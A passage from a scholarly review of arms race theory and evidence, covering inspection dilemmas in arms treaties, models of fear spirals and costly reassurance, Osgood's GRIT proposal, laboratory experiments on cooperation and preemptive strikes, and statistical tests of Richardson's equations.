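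where V is the value that the deal saves the two sides and G is B's gain from being newly armed rather than punished. The part in square brackets is the chance that A finds out. Either the attempt succeeds, which A can't fail to notice, or it doesn't and A detects it anyway with probability τ (tau). The harder the new weapon would hit A, the larger G is and the better A's detection has to be. That is why they think a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a limit of zero.

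An inspection by state A to confirm that state B's base holds no banned missiles may also show A how to attack the base. If A learns enough, it would do better to exploit what it knows than to keep the deal, so B will not allow inspections that thorough. A deal therefore requires inspections thorough enough to reassure A but not so thorough that they endanger B. Suppose A needs a 60 per cent chance of catching a breach, but inspections that give it a 40 per cent chance would already show it where to strike. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both, although both would prefer a treaty to an arms race.

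The model implies that a deal would always be available if inspection gave away nothing of military use, however fast B could arm and however slowly A could respond. B can arm quickly whether or not it signs, and with perfect inspection A learns of a breach at once and responds no more slowly than it would have without a treaty. Signing therefore leaves A no worse off, and both sides save money. A improves the settlement, which raises R, until B no longer gains by cheating. This result requires a dispute that the two can divide in any proportion, and arming that is unlikely to succeed in any one short round. Fearon's model meets neither condition, because his states cannot compensate each other and a unit of arms is ready before the rival can respond. Coe and Vaynman treat that head start as another limit on what A can observe, but it seems to me a different problem, because inspectors cannot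 speed up A's response.

### Three tests of the inspection argument

Coe and Vaynman look for three outcomes: a deal without inspectors where a state can see enough from outside, a deal with inspectors where inspection is fairly safe, and no deal where inspection is needed but dangerous. They check these against what officials believed at the time about cheating, detection and secrets.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their case of inspection that was both necessary and dangerous. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and outsiders learned of most of its biological weapons programme only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, so the United States had little faith in outside monitoring. But the office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and he lived in the palaces large enough to hide a laboratory. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams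 while helping people who wanted to overthrow him. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American officials mostly took its obstruction as proof that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were nearly impossible to hide, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription let an army grow quickly. Inspection might have worked, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament closely after 1919 and thought they had done it well. Britain refused to be inspected because inspection would reveal what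 the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried that France would discover how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. The model describes a slightly different danger, in which the inspecting state uses what it learns against the state it inspects.

In two Cold War cases, arms talks failed and later talks succeeded. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks led to the SALT I agreement in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. Intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to count. In the first round of negotiations over them, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would see too much. In the second round, the Americans proposed access to a single factory,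 where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles are the best of these tests, because the countries and the weapons stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the rounds, and his government decided that the Soviet military was using secrecy to cover up waste and incompetence. A leader who wanted a treaty more would also have been more willing to discount the risks of inspection. The failed talks have the opposite problem, since a government that doesn't want a treaty can always use secrecy as an excuse, and the papers from 1955 that Evangelista cites suggest that the American government didn't want one then.

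### Spirals between peaceful states

Inspectors can count a government's missiles but can't see whether it would exploit an advantage. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Baliga and Sjöström prove that a little doubt about this can make an arms race certain.

In their model, two governments choose at the same time whether to arm. If neither arms, each gets 0. A government that arms pays a cost c, which only it knows, and gains a small amount μ (mu) if the other has not armed. An unarmed government loses d if the other arms. Suppose that μ is 0.4, d is 10, and c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. The 5 per cent of governments with a cost below 0.4 will arm whatever the other does. The rest have the preferences of a stag hunt.

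If a government thinks the other will arm with probability p, it arms when its own cost is below 0.4(1 − p) + 10p. With p at 5 per cent, the threshold is 0.88, and 11 per cent of governments fall below it. But if 11 per cent will arm, the threshold rises to about 1.5, and 18 per cent fall below that. Repeating the calculation raises the share to 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, and then to everybody. All of this happens in the governments' reasoning about each other, before anyone has bought a weapon. A government with a cost of 5 would hold back if it had to worry only about the 5 per cent that are truly aggressive, but it arms because it knows that its rival has the same worry about it.

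The chain does not always end with every government arming. If 5 per cent of governments are still aggressive but practically all the others have a cost above 4, the bar is still 0.88 after the first step, no other government falls below it, and only the aggressive ones arm. Baliga and Sjöström show that, when μ is small, everybody arms if F(c)d ≥ c for every cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments whose cost is c or lower. Otherwise there is also an equilibrium in which some hold back. The spiral therefore needs enough governments that are nearly aggressive, then enough that are nearly as aggressive as those, and so on.

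It also requires each government to be unsure of the other's cost of arming. If everyone knew that one government's cost was high, its rival would have no reason to fear it, and the chain would not start. This is the best theoretical case for a state to make its peaceful aims plain without waiting for its rival, provided that others believe it.

Talk alone may make an arms race less likely, even though every government wants its rival to disarm and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful whatever it plans to do, which makes such claims hard to believe. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which governments with middling costs of arming make a hawkish statement, while both the peaceful and the very aggressive make a dovish one. If both statements are dovish, the peaceful governments hold back. If both are hawkish, neither government arms, because each has revealed that it is tough but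 not aggressive. If the statements differ, both arm. Since the middling governments have left the dovish group, the chain that ran through them is broken. When aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of a race falls from one to almost zero.

This peace is fragile. The same game has another equilibrium in which neither government believes what the other says, and even in the peaceful equilibrium a peaceful government sometimes trusts an aggressive one and suffers for it. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed an agreement in 1935 to keep the German fleet at 35 per cent of the British one and did not mean to honour it. Fear does not always lead governments to arm, however. In a later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), Baliga and Sjöström find that hostile choices reinforce each other when conflict does little damage and moving first is a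 large advantage. Otherwise, one side's toughness makes the other more inclined to back down.

### Costly reassurance

Any state can claim to be trustworthy, so one that wants to be believed may do better to take a risk that an exploitative state would refuse. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this as a two-round game, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes in detail. A trustworthy state gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. An exploitative state has the same payoffs, except that it gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other. Neither state knows which kind the other is. The payoffs in the first round are multiplied by α (alpha), so a small α makes that round a trial with little at stake.

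Let t be the chance that the other side is trustworthy. An exploitative state that pretends to be trustworthy in the first round loses α, whichever kind of partner it has. It then has a chance t of gaining 2 by fooling its partner in the second round, so pretending is not worthwhile if α is greater than 2t. A trustworthy state that cooperates gains α in the first round and 2 in the second if its partner is trustworthy, and loses α if its partner is not. Cooperating is worthwhile if α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t). When α is between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t), only trustworthy states cooperate in the first round, and each state then knows whether the other is trustworthy.

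The gap between those limits never closes completely, which is why Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other however little trust they start with. He was replying to offensive realists, who hold that states can't learn each other's intentions and must assume the worst. But the gap narrows quickly as t falls. With t at 20 per cent, α must lie between 0.40 and 0.67; at 10 per cent, between 0.20 and 0.25; and at 5 per cent, between 0.10 and 0.11. Two very suspicious governments would have to judge the stakes of their first step almost exactly, and agree on them. Yoder and Haynes report that even laboratory subjects with printed payoffs found reassurance harder when trust was low.

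Real signals are seldom that clean, because some exploitative states will take the step too. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that its rival is trustworthy or exploitative. It then sees the rival take a costly step that 80 per cent of trustworthy states would take and 30 per cent of exploitative ones. The chance that the rival is trustworthy is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

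That is above the 2/3 that the stag hunt payoffs required, so a government that would have armed now holds back. If the rival had not taken the step, the chance would have fallen to 22 per cent. If 60 per cent of exploitative states had been willing to take it, the chance would have risen only to 57 per cent, which is not enough.

By the same calculation, a single gesture would raise a government's confidence in its rival from 40 per cent to only 64 per cent. If the loss from being exploited is so great that the threshold is 96 per cent, a government that began at 50 per cent would need to see four such gestures. Even that assumes each gesture provides new evidence, but a rival planning one large betrayal would willingly make all four.

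### Osgood's small first steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a practical version of this decades before Kydd's model. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told Tocsin, a Harvard student group, that the arms race itself gave grounds for hope, because each side answered the other's hostile moves so promptly that it might answer peaceful ones as well. He suggested that America withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early-warning system work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first.

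In his 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, he named the policy GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, and called it an arms race in reverse. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprints his six rules. A state should take steps of several kinds, in several places, that its opponent cannot predict. It should announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy and invite the other side to respond in some form. It must be sincere. It should take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates, and continue for a considerable time even without an immediate response.

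The last two rules are compatible if a state keeps taking low-risk steps without an answer and saves the risky ones until it gets one. Osgood's reasoning depends on the opponent being hostile mainly out of fear, noticing the steps and reading them correctly, and being unable to do much harm by exploiting them. The third condition is a problem because, in Kydd's model, even an exploitative state will readily take a step that gives up little, so a reply to a small gesture is weak evidence of trustworthiness. A series of small exchanges might calm both publics and start negotiations without showing either government what the other would do with a real advantage. Bidgood cites a similar objection by Wheeler, that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who is trustworthy on small matters will be so on larger ones, where the temptation is greater. Bidgood also notes that Osgood's 1980 version had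 ten rules and put much more weight on protecting the state that goes first.

In *Unilateral Initiatives*, written in the 1960s, Horowitz called the approach a strategy in search of a theory. He thought its advocates assumed that American and Soviet society were growing alike, and that officials under stress would respond reasonably to reasonable gestures. He also thought such gestures would frighten workers in arms factories, whose jobs depended on the Cold War. He considered a step genuine only if the state taking it did not demand reciprocity, whereas Osgood wanted the state to invite it explicitly. Governments tried something like Osgood's proposal in 1963, and psychologists tried it in the laboratory, so the argument does not have to rest on theory.

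### Giving up options by turns

Osgood's steps change what the rival believes, while the computer scientists Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, study steps that change what a player can do. In their model, two players take turns permanently giving up some of their options until one of them stops, and then they play the game that is left. Both players know each other's aims.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, if one player gives up the option of racing, the other has no reason to follow, since it can now race against a rival that can't. Deng and Conitzer add a third option, called Painful, that hurts the other side but is worse for both than an ordinary race. Both players face the same payoffs, so the table shows only one player's.

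| Own choice | Payoff if the rival races | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival picks Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Hold back | 0 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Painful | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Racing is still the best choice whatever the other player does, so without disarmament both race and each gets 1. If the first player gives up racing and the second races anyway, the first player's best reply is the Painful option, and each gets 0.5. The second player does better to give up racing too, after which holding back is best for both and each gets 3. The first player can safely give up racing first because it keeps the Painful option, which lets it retaliate.

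They also find a way out of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma if players can give up part of an option. Each player caps the probability with which it may defect or, on another reading, the share of its resources that it may put into arms. If both know which cut will be the last, nobody will make it, since no cut by the other side will follow. Nobody will then make the cut before it, and so on back to the first. So after each cut, a random draw ends the process with probability q. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player loses one unit for each unit it cuts from its own cap and gains three for each unit the other cuts. If each cut leaves a fraction k of the previous cap, the other side's next cut will be k times as large as the player's own and will happen with probability 1 − q. A cut is therefore worth making if 3k(1 − q) is at least 1. With a 10 per cent chance of stopping, each player can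 cut its cap by up to 63 per cent at a time. With a 50 per cent chance, it can cut by no more than a third.

Deng and Conitzer prove that such partial cuts can reach any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves in the original game, and that a fairly small number of rounds gets close to it. When players can only give up whole options, working out whether a given outcome is reachable can be impractically hard in large games. These results depend on each player seeing what the other has given up and on neither being able to take an option back, as a state could if it scrapped its missiles but kept the factory.

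The effect of a small cut can also depend on how many arms are left. In Deng and Conitzer's prisoner's dilemma, a cut of a given size hurts the player who makes it equally at any level of arms. In Fearon's model, a state wins if it has m times as many arms as its rival, so one unit matters more when there are fewer. Take m as 1.5 again, and let two states with seven units each take turns to scrap one. They can get down to five each without either ever being able to win by secretly building one more. The next cut leaves five against four, and the state with five could build a sixth and attack. Three units each would be stable if both states could get there at the same moment, but they can't do it safely by taking turns.

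## Laboratory experiments and simulations

When rivals meet repeatedly, mutual restraint and an endless race can both be equilibria, and we can't tell from the mathematics which one people will reach. Economists and psychologists have tried to find out by having volunteers, mostly students, play such games for small sums.

### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Nobody can play a game for ever in a laboratory, so after each round a computer decides at random whether the same two players play another. A 90 per cent chance of another round gives a player the same reason to care about the future as a δ of 0.9.

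*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Each subject played a series of games and so had time to learn. The table shows estimates from these data of the percentage of players who hold back in the first round of a game, for one fairly mild set of payoffs.

| | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
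|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Seventh game | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Fifteenth game | 20 | 50 | 81 |

Beginners hold back only a little more often when another round is likely. By the fifteenth game, people have learned to race when the game will probably end at once and to hold back when it will probably go on. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan ran the first experiment of this kind in 1978, with each subject playing only one game under each condition. Restraint rose only from 19 to 36 per cent as the chance of another round increased over the same range. No government gets to run the same arms race fifteen times, so even with historians to advise it, a government is probably closer to the beginners in the top row of the table than to the experienced players in the bottom row.

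The formula for repeated games also puts the threshold for restraint too low. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, it allows mutual restraint once δ reaches 1/3. Dal Bó and Fréchette compare this with a stricter threshold, 0.6 for the same payoffs, at which holding back starts to have the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to race for ever or to hold back until betrayed. When δ lay between the two thresholds, subjects held back about as rarely as in a game played once. Above the stricter threshold, 56 per cent of subjects held back at the start of their seventh game, compared with 16 per cent below it.

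Even above that threshold, results varied widely. Two of the experiments had the same 87.5 per cent chance of another round and a similar temptation to race. When subjects lost little by being exploited, 86 per cent held back at the start of the seventh game. When they lost about ten times as much, only about a third did. The formula leaves out this loss, which clearly affects whether people start by holding back.

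Dal Bó and Fréchette wrote or co-wrote 40 per cent of the papers, which supplied 73 per cent of the subjects, but their main results hold when they use only other researchers' data. A more important limit is that players in these games learn the other side's last move immediately and without error. Rivals who rely on spies and satellites face delays and false alarms, so the figures probably overstate how well they would cooperate.

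### Many players who only need assurance

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, removed the temptation to defect. Each member of a group chose a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's pay depended on their own number and the lowest number chosen in the group. Each member earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another member chose 1 earned 10 cents. This is a stag hunt for many players, since nobody gains by choosing a lower number than the rest.

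In Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's experiments, choices in groups of 14 to 16 fell toward 1, the lowest option. By the tenth round, 72 per cent of the subjects were choosing 1 and earning little more than half of what they could all have earned. When the same two people played together repeatedly, nearly all the pairs reached 7, the highest option. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern, which the usual refinements of equilibrium theory do not explain, to people's uncertainty about what the others will do.

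The larger the group, the more confidence a player needs in each of the others. Suppose everybody will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile only if the chance that all the others choose it is at least one half. With one partner, a player must think that person at least 50 per cent likely to choose 7. In a group of 15, a player would have to think each of the other 14 about 95 per cent likely to do so.

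These payoffs resemble those of a ban that a single cheat would ruin, such as the abolition of nuclear weapons. They are much less like those facing the ten colleges, where each rival that spends less makes the prize a little cheaper for everyone else. Large groups do badly in this game partly because the experimenters made the result depend on the most cautious member's choice.

### Who answers a first step?

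The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested Osgood's plan of small, announced concessions in the laboratory. In Lindskold and Collins (1978), *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, 32 individuals and 32 groups played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that followed one of four scripts. Under Osgood's script, the opponent opened with a general statement of intent, announced its choices in advance and retaliated to some extent when the subject exploited it. Under tit-for-tat, it cooperated first and then copied the subject's last move, without sending messages. Under a competitive script, it made deceptive announcements, and under the last script it cooperated half the time.

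Osgood's script drew the most cooperation from both groups and individuals. This is encouraging because governments decide in groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals. But Osgood's script included communication and tit-for-tat did not, which may explain the difference in cooperation.

Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, tested the effects of strategy and communication separately. Forty men and forty women played a version with six levels of choice, which Betz described to them as an arms race. The scripted opponent used either Osgood's strategy or tit-for-tat, and either did or did not communicate. Osgood's strategy drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat and worked best with messages. Subjects also exploited it more often, which led Betz to suggest that it may need changes to protect its user.

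So people often follow a first step, at least when little is at stake, but a frightened government might not. Betz's result also bears on the claim that whoever holds back first loses, since the same policy can bring a competitor both more cooperation and more exploitation. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single exploitation does, which in a laboratory is very little. Both experiments used a scripted opponent, so they cannot show whether two real players would have started the exchange on their own.

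Yoder and Haynes used real players on both sides to test Kydd's model of costly reassurance, in which a trustworthy state proves itself by taking a risk that an exploitative one would refuse. Their 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, each played a few dozen short games with randomly chosen partners. The computer assigned each player to be trustworthy or exploitative and told both the chance that the other was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. Each game had two rounds. Mutual cooperation in the second round paid trustworthy players a dollar each, and the stakes in the first ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much.

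As Kydd's model implies, cooperative first moves helped most when the first-round stakes were moderate. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so a partner could infer little from one. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, trustworthy players made nearly 85 per cent of the cooperative moves, but far fewer players were willing to take the risk.

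Players cooperated much less than the model predicted, however. Among pairs in which both players were trustworthy, the share who cooperated in the second round peaked at just over 40 per cent across all levels of trust, and at 54 per cent when trust was high. When trust was low, such pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. Many of these players gave up money by refusing to cooperate at the start. With high trust and a first round worth 0.6 of the second, cooperating had an expected payoff of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for refusing.

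The refusers were also worse judges of their partners, correctly guessing whether a partner was trustworthy 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who had cooperated. Seeing the partner cooperate also raised their confidence less. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people are disposed to assume the worst, and that the situation does not force everyone to do so. If they are right, the same concession might succeed with one foreign minister and fail with another. They acknowledge that policymakers may reason better than students, in which case the laboratory results would be too pessimistic.

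### Fear without greed

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player may race out of greed or fear, and observers can't tell which from the choice alone. Some experimenters have removed greed as a motive by making aggression unprofitable.

*The Preemptive Strike Game* (Simunovic) describes a game in which two strangers each see a red button on a screen. If neither presses it before time runs out, both receive the highest possible payoff. A player who presses it takes a loss, while the other takes a larger one and can no longer press. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) found that a significant proportion of players pressed the button anyway. It made no difference whether the experimenters had put the other player in the same arbitrary group or a different one. A follow-up with 176 participants, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), confirmed that people attacked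 out of fear, not spite.

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost everything earned so far, earned much less in later rounds and could not retaliate. They ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and considerably less hostility where players trusted each other.

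Neither of these games includes an arms race. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added one in *Arms Races and Conflict*. They report that fear led up to 80 per cent of subjects to strike in the earlier game. For the new one, they recruited 228 undergraduates at Monash University in Australia and paired them for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. In any round, a player could pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all earnings to date and 90 per cent of future ones. If the two had the same number, the strike ruined both. Rockets had no other use and a strike brought in no money, so players who cared only about money, and believed the same of each other, would never have bought a rocket or struck.

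| Version of the game | Pairs in which a player struck | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| The same head start, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

In the basic version, 12 of the 29 pairs bought a rocket in every round, so each player spent AU$12 to end up level. In the other 17 pairs, one player fell behind, and in 13 of those the player who was ahead struck, nine of them immediately. This is about the clearest laboratory evidence that a competitor who holds back alone loses. But the result depends on a rule that gives total victory to whoever is one rocket ahead. In Fearon's model, where an attacker needs a larger margin, falling one unit behind is often harmless.

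Greed for money did not drive the players, because there was none to win. When Abbink and colleagues surveyed them afterwards, 82 per cent of those who had bought rockets in the first two versions gave security as their reason, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to strike, though people may prefer to describe themselves as cautious. Three of the 13 strikes came in the last round, when the striker had nothing left to protect, and those look more like spite.

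Hiding the rockets cut the number of strikes by more than three quarters. One player also fell behind in 16 of these pairs, but neither player could see it, and all 16 pairs stayed at peace. This casts some doubt on the view that openness helps rivals hold back. A frightened player who can count the other side's weapons can tell when it is safe to attack. Coe and Vaynman found a similar danger in inspections. Secrecy saved no money, however, because players spent about as much on rockets as before, and a treaty to limit weapons would still need some way to count them.

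Strikes became more common when one player started half a rocket ahead, so that the two could never be level, although with so few pairs the difference from the basic version is only just statistically significant. Most of the strikes came when the gap was half a rocket. Of the nine pairs that stayed at peace, seven had a gap of at least one and a half rockets, and in three of those the weaker player bought nothing. So a player could sometimes hold back alone safely if it was so far behind that it posed no threat. But seven pairs are not many, and because the players chose their own gaps, peaceful people may simply have ended up further apart.

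In the version with trade, players could also divide AU$7 between them in each round if they agreed on the split. A strike ended the trading. Strikes occurred in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 70 per cent without trade, and pairs that stayed at peace almost always agreed on a split. Trade made the arms race less dangerous, but players still bought about as many rockets as they did without trade.

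Players could not scrap rockets, so the experiment cannot show how people would disarm. Abbink and colleagues propose adding that option. In *Preventive Wars* (2022), a later experimental study of rising and dominant powers, Abbink, Dong and Huang found that attacks became rarer when players could commit themselves, talk to each other or play repeatedly.

Arms can also make people more careful. *The Costs of Conflict* describes an experiment in which subjects repeatedly chose how heavily to arm and then whether to cooperate or fight. Cooperation was nearly a third higher when heavier arms made fighting more destructive than when the damage did not depend on how well armed they were. Defenders of nuclear deterrence could fairly cite this result, though opponents could answer that the subjects had only their winnings to lose.

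### Spending for the sake of winning

People also overspend in contests, and the economist Roman Sheremeta thinks this is partly because they enjoy winning. His paper *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) reviewed 30 experiments in which subjects spent money for a chance at a prize. In the median experiment, they spent 72 per cent more than the equilibrium amount. In one of Sheremeta's earlier experiments, more than 40 per cent of subjects spent money in a contest for a prize worth nothing.

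If the ten colleges competing for $40 million overspent by the same proportion, each would spend about $6.2 million instead of $3.6 million. Together they would spend $62 million on a $40 million prize, and each would lose $2.2 million on average. A college that cared only about money would then do best to stop competing, even if the others kept spending, because no amount of spending would earn back its cost. The race continues because the others care about something besides money. A spending cap is also worth more to the colleges than the standard model implies.

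Budgets, boards and accountants restrain university officials but not students in an experiment. Officials also have supporters who want to win far more than experimental subjects do. The laboratory results alone can't show whether the restraints or the supporters have more effect.

### The Heritage Foundation's arms race game

Baker Spring, a research fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, ran an exercise that was closer to real arms policy than any of these games but is much weaker as evidence. Experts played the parts of seven states and responded to crises and arms control proposals, some of which had the United States holding back on its own. Holmes (2009), in *Defense Games and Arms Races*, reports that in most cases a majority of the states, including Russia, did not respond in kind and built as many nuclear weapons as they could afford. Three of the seven put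 their forces on alert when the United States took its own off alert, and four made their nuclear command systems more secret when it made its own more transparent.

Kim Holmes, then the foundation's vice president for foreign and defence policy, used the column to argue against President Obama's hope that American restraint would encourage others to disarm. Holmes wanted the United States to keep its defences as strong as possible, reasoning that a wide lead discourages rivals from trying to catch up. The peaceful pairs with wide gaps in the rocket game give that idea a little support.

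The exercise itself gives it less support. An expert playing Russia chooses what he thinks Russia would do, so the result reflects what the experts believed. Each state had one player or team, so a different choice of experts could have changed the majority. Unlike the students, the players had no money at stake. Most importantly, Holmes describes no comparison game in which the United States did not hold back. Holmes's own explanation is that some countries want nuclear weapons to gain an advantage over others, not because they fear America. If so, they might have built just as many whatever the United States did, and its restraint would have failed to stop the race but not made it worse.

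The role-play included allies, which the two-player experiments leave out. America's allies took its restraint as a sign that it was backing away from defending them and began their own defence measures, which escalated the crisis. A state that holds back may therefore have to reassure its allies as well as its rivals.

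## Statistical studies of arms races and treaties

Records of military budgets and weapons counts go back more than a century, so statisticians can check whether one state's arms follow its rival's. Most have started from a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War.

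### Richardson's equations

Let x and y be the arms of two rival states. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first term is reaction, which makes a state build arms faster the more its rival has. The second is fatigue, which slows building as the state's own arms increase. The last is grievance, which pushes a state to arm no matter how many arms its rival has.

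Suppose both states have a reaction of 0.5, a fatigue of 1 and a grievance of 10. Each stops building when its arms equal half its rival's plus 10, so both settle at 20 units. If one state goes to zero and stays there, the other falls only to 10, because its grievance remains. With smaller cuts, too, the other state gives up half a unit for each unit the first gives up. To stay disarmed, the first state must also depart from its own equation, in which its grievance and its rival's remaining arms push it to rebuild.

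How far rivals follow then depends on the ratio of reaction to fatigue. If reaction is zero they don't follow at all, and if it is half of fatigue they follow halfway. In the model, one state's restraint can still end the race, but it leaves that state outgunned. If reaction is 1.5 and fatigue is 1, two states that both respond will build without limit, but if one holds its arms at zero, its rival's fall to 10.

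Richardson said his arms race equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) explains why they are hard to test. Richardson fitted them to the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth in that spending as support for them. But spending would also grow exponentially if each country had an arms industry that kept winning larger orders at home, or if both sides were responding to a third party.

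Anyone testing the equations must also decide whether to count money or warheads, which exchange rate to use, and how long one side takes to respond to the other. A test may fail only because one of these choices was wrong, and a researcher can keep changing them until the result agrees with what they already believed.

### Do rivals react to each other?

Some governments have announced in advance how they would react to their rivals' arming. From 1889, Britain's stated policy was to keep a navy as large as the next two combined. Statistical evidence that countries react steadily to their rivals is much scarcer. The best case is India and Pakistan, whose military spending fitted Richardson-type equations from 1962 to 1997. Smith reports that the relationship then seemed to break down, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

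Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, tested whether countries spent a larger share of their income on the military when their rivals spent more. They studied 136 countries from 1988 to 2003, allowing for each country's wealth, population, form of government and any wars it was fighting. Rivals' spending had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant. The spending of all the countries that affected a country's security, most of them neighbours, had a clear effect. Dunne and colleagues suggest that states may copy their neighbours' latest equipment without feeling threatened by it. A regional crisis that frightened every country at once could produce the same pattern.

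These results don't show that rivals ignore each other. The method measures changes within each country over time, so if two enemies have both spent heavily and steadily for decades, their rivalry adds almost nothing to the estimate. Most of the period studied also came after the Cold War, when many countries were cutting their forces.

Results for the superpowers depend on what researchers count. Correa and Kim (1992), in *A Causal Analysis of the Defense Expenditures*, concluded that inertia and domestic politics determined American spending, while inertia and relations with the United States determined Soviet spending. Aboughoushe (1992), in the doctoral dissertation *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*, argued that researchers had missed the arms race by adding everything together. He treated it as several smaller races and tested each on yearly warhead counts.

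| Warheads counted | Years | Reaction between the superpowers |
|---|---|---|
| On land-based missiles | 1960–71 | Strong but uneven |
| On submarines | 1972–87 | Yes |
| All strategic warheads | 1967–84 | None |

If a state answers new submarines with submarines of its own and pays for them by buying fewer bombers, its total may not show the reaction. Dividing the total by weapon type could reveal it, but twelve or sixteen yearly figures are very few for a model with many variables, and a researcher who tests several divisions is more likely to find a pattern by chance.

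### The dispute over "action and reaction"

The statistics matter politically because Americans have argued for decades over whether their own weapons lead rivals to build more. In 1969 and 1970, opponents of Safeguard, a planned American missile defence, said the Soviet Union would respond to it with more missiles. Critics of new nuclear weapons still make the same kind of argument, and many add that if the United States held back, its rivals would too.

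The strategist Colin Gray spent years attacking the argument. In *The Urge to Compete* (1974), he quoted Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who advised President Kennedy, as saying that each superpower "is running an arms race with itself". In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), he went further and suggested that "arms race" might be mainly a metaphor. He thought the Soviet military "lumbers", following five-year plans and its own doctrine. By his account, the Soviets responded to the overall size of the American defence effort and adjusted their tactics to particular American weapons, but did not answer a major American programme with one of their own.

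Gray's pattern is almost the opposite of what Aboughoushe found, which was reactions in particular classes of weapon but not in the total. The two are not quite comparable, because Gray had budgets in mind and Aboughoushe counted warheads. Gray inferred his pattern from his reading of Soviet doctrine and history, and it is not a settled result.

The National Institute for Public Policy, which published Gray's 1982 paper and favours modernising American nuclear forces, also published *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* by Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021). They reviewed American policy since the late 1960s and interviewed former officials. They accept that the two sides influenced each other but deny that the United States led the process, and they report no evidence that American restraint led others to do the same. Several of the officials cited Harold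 Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

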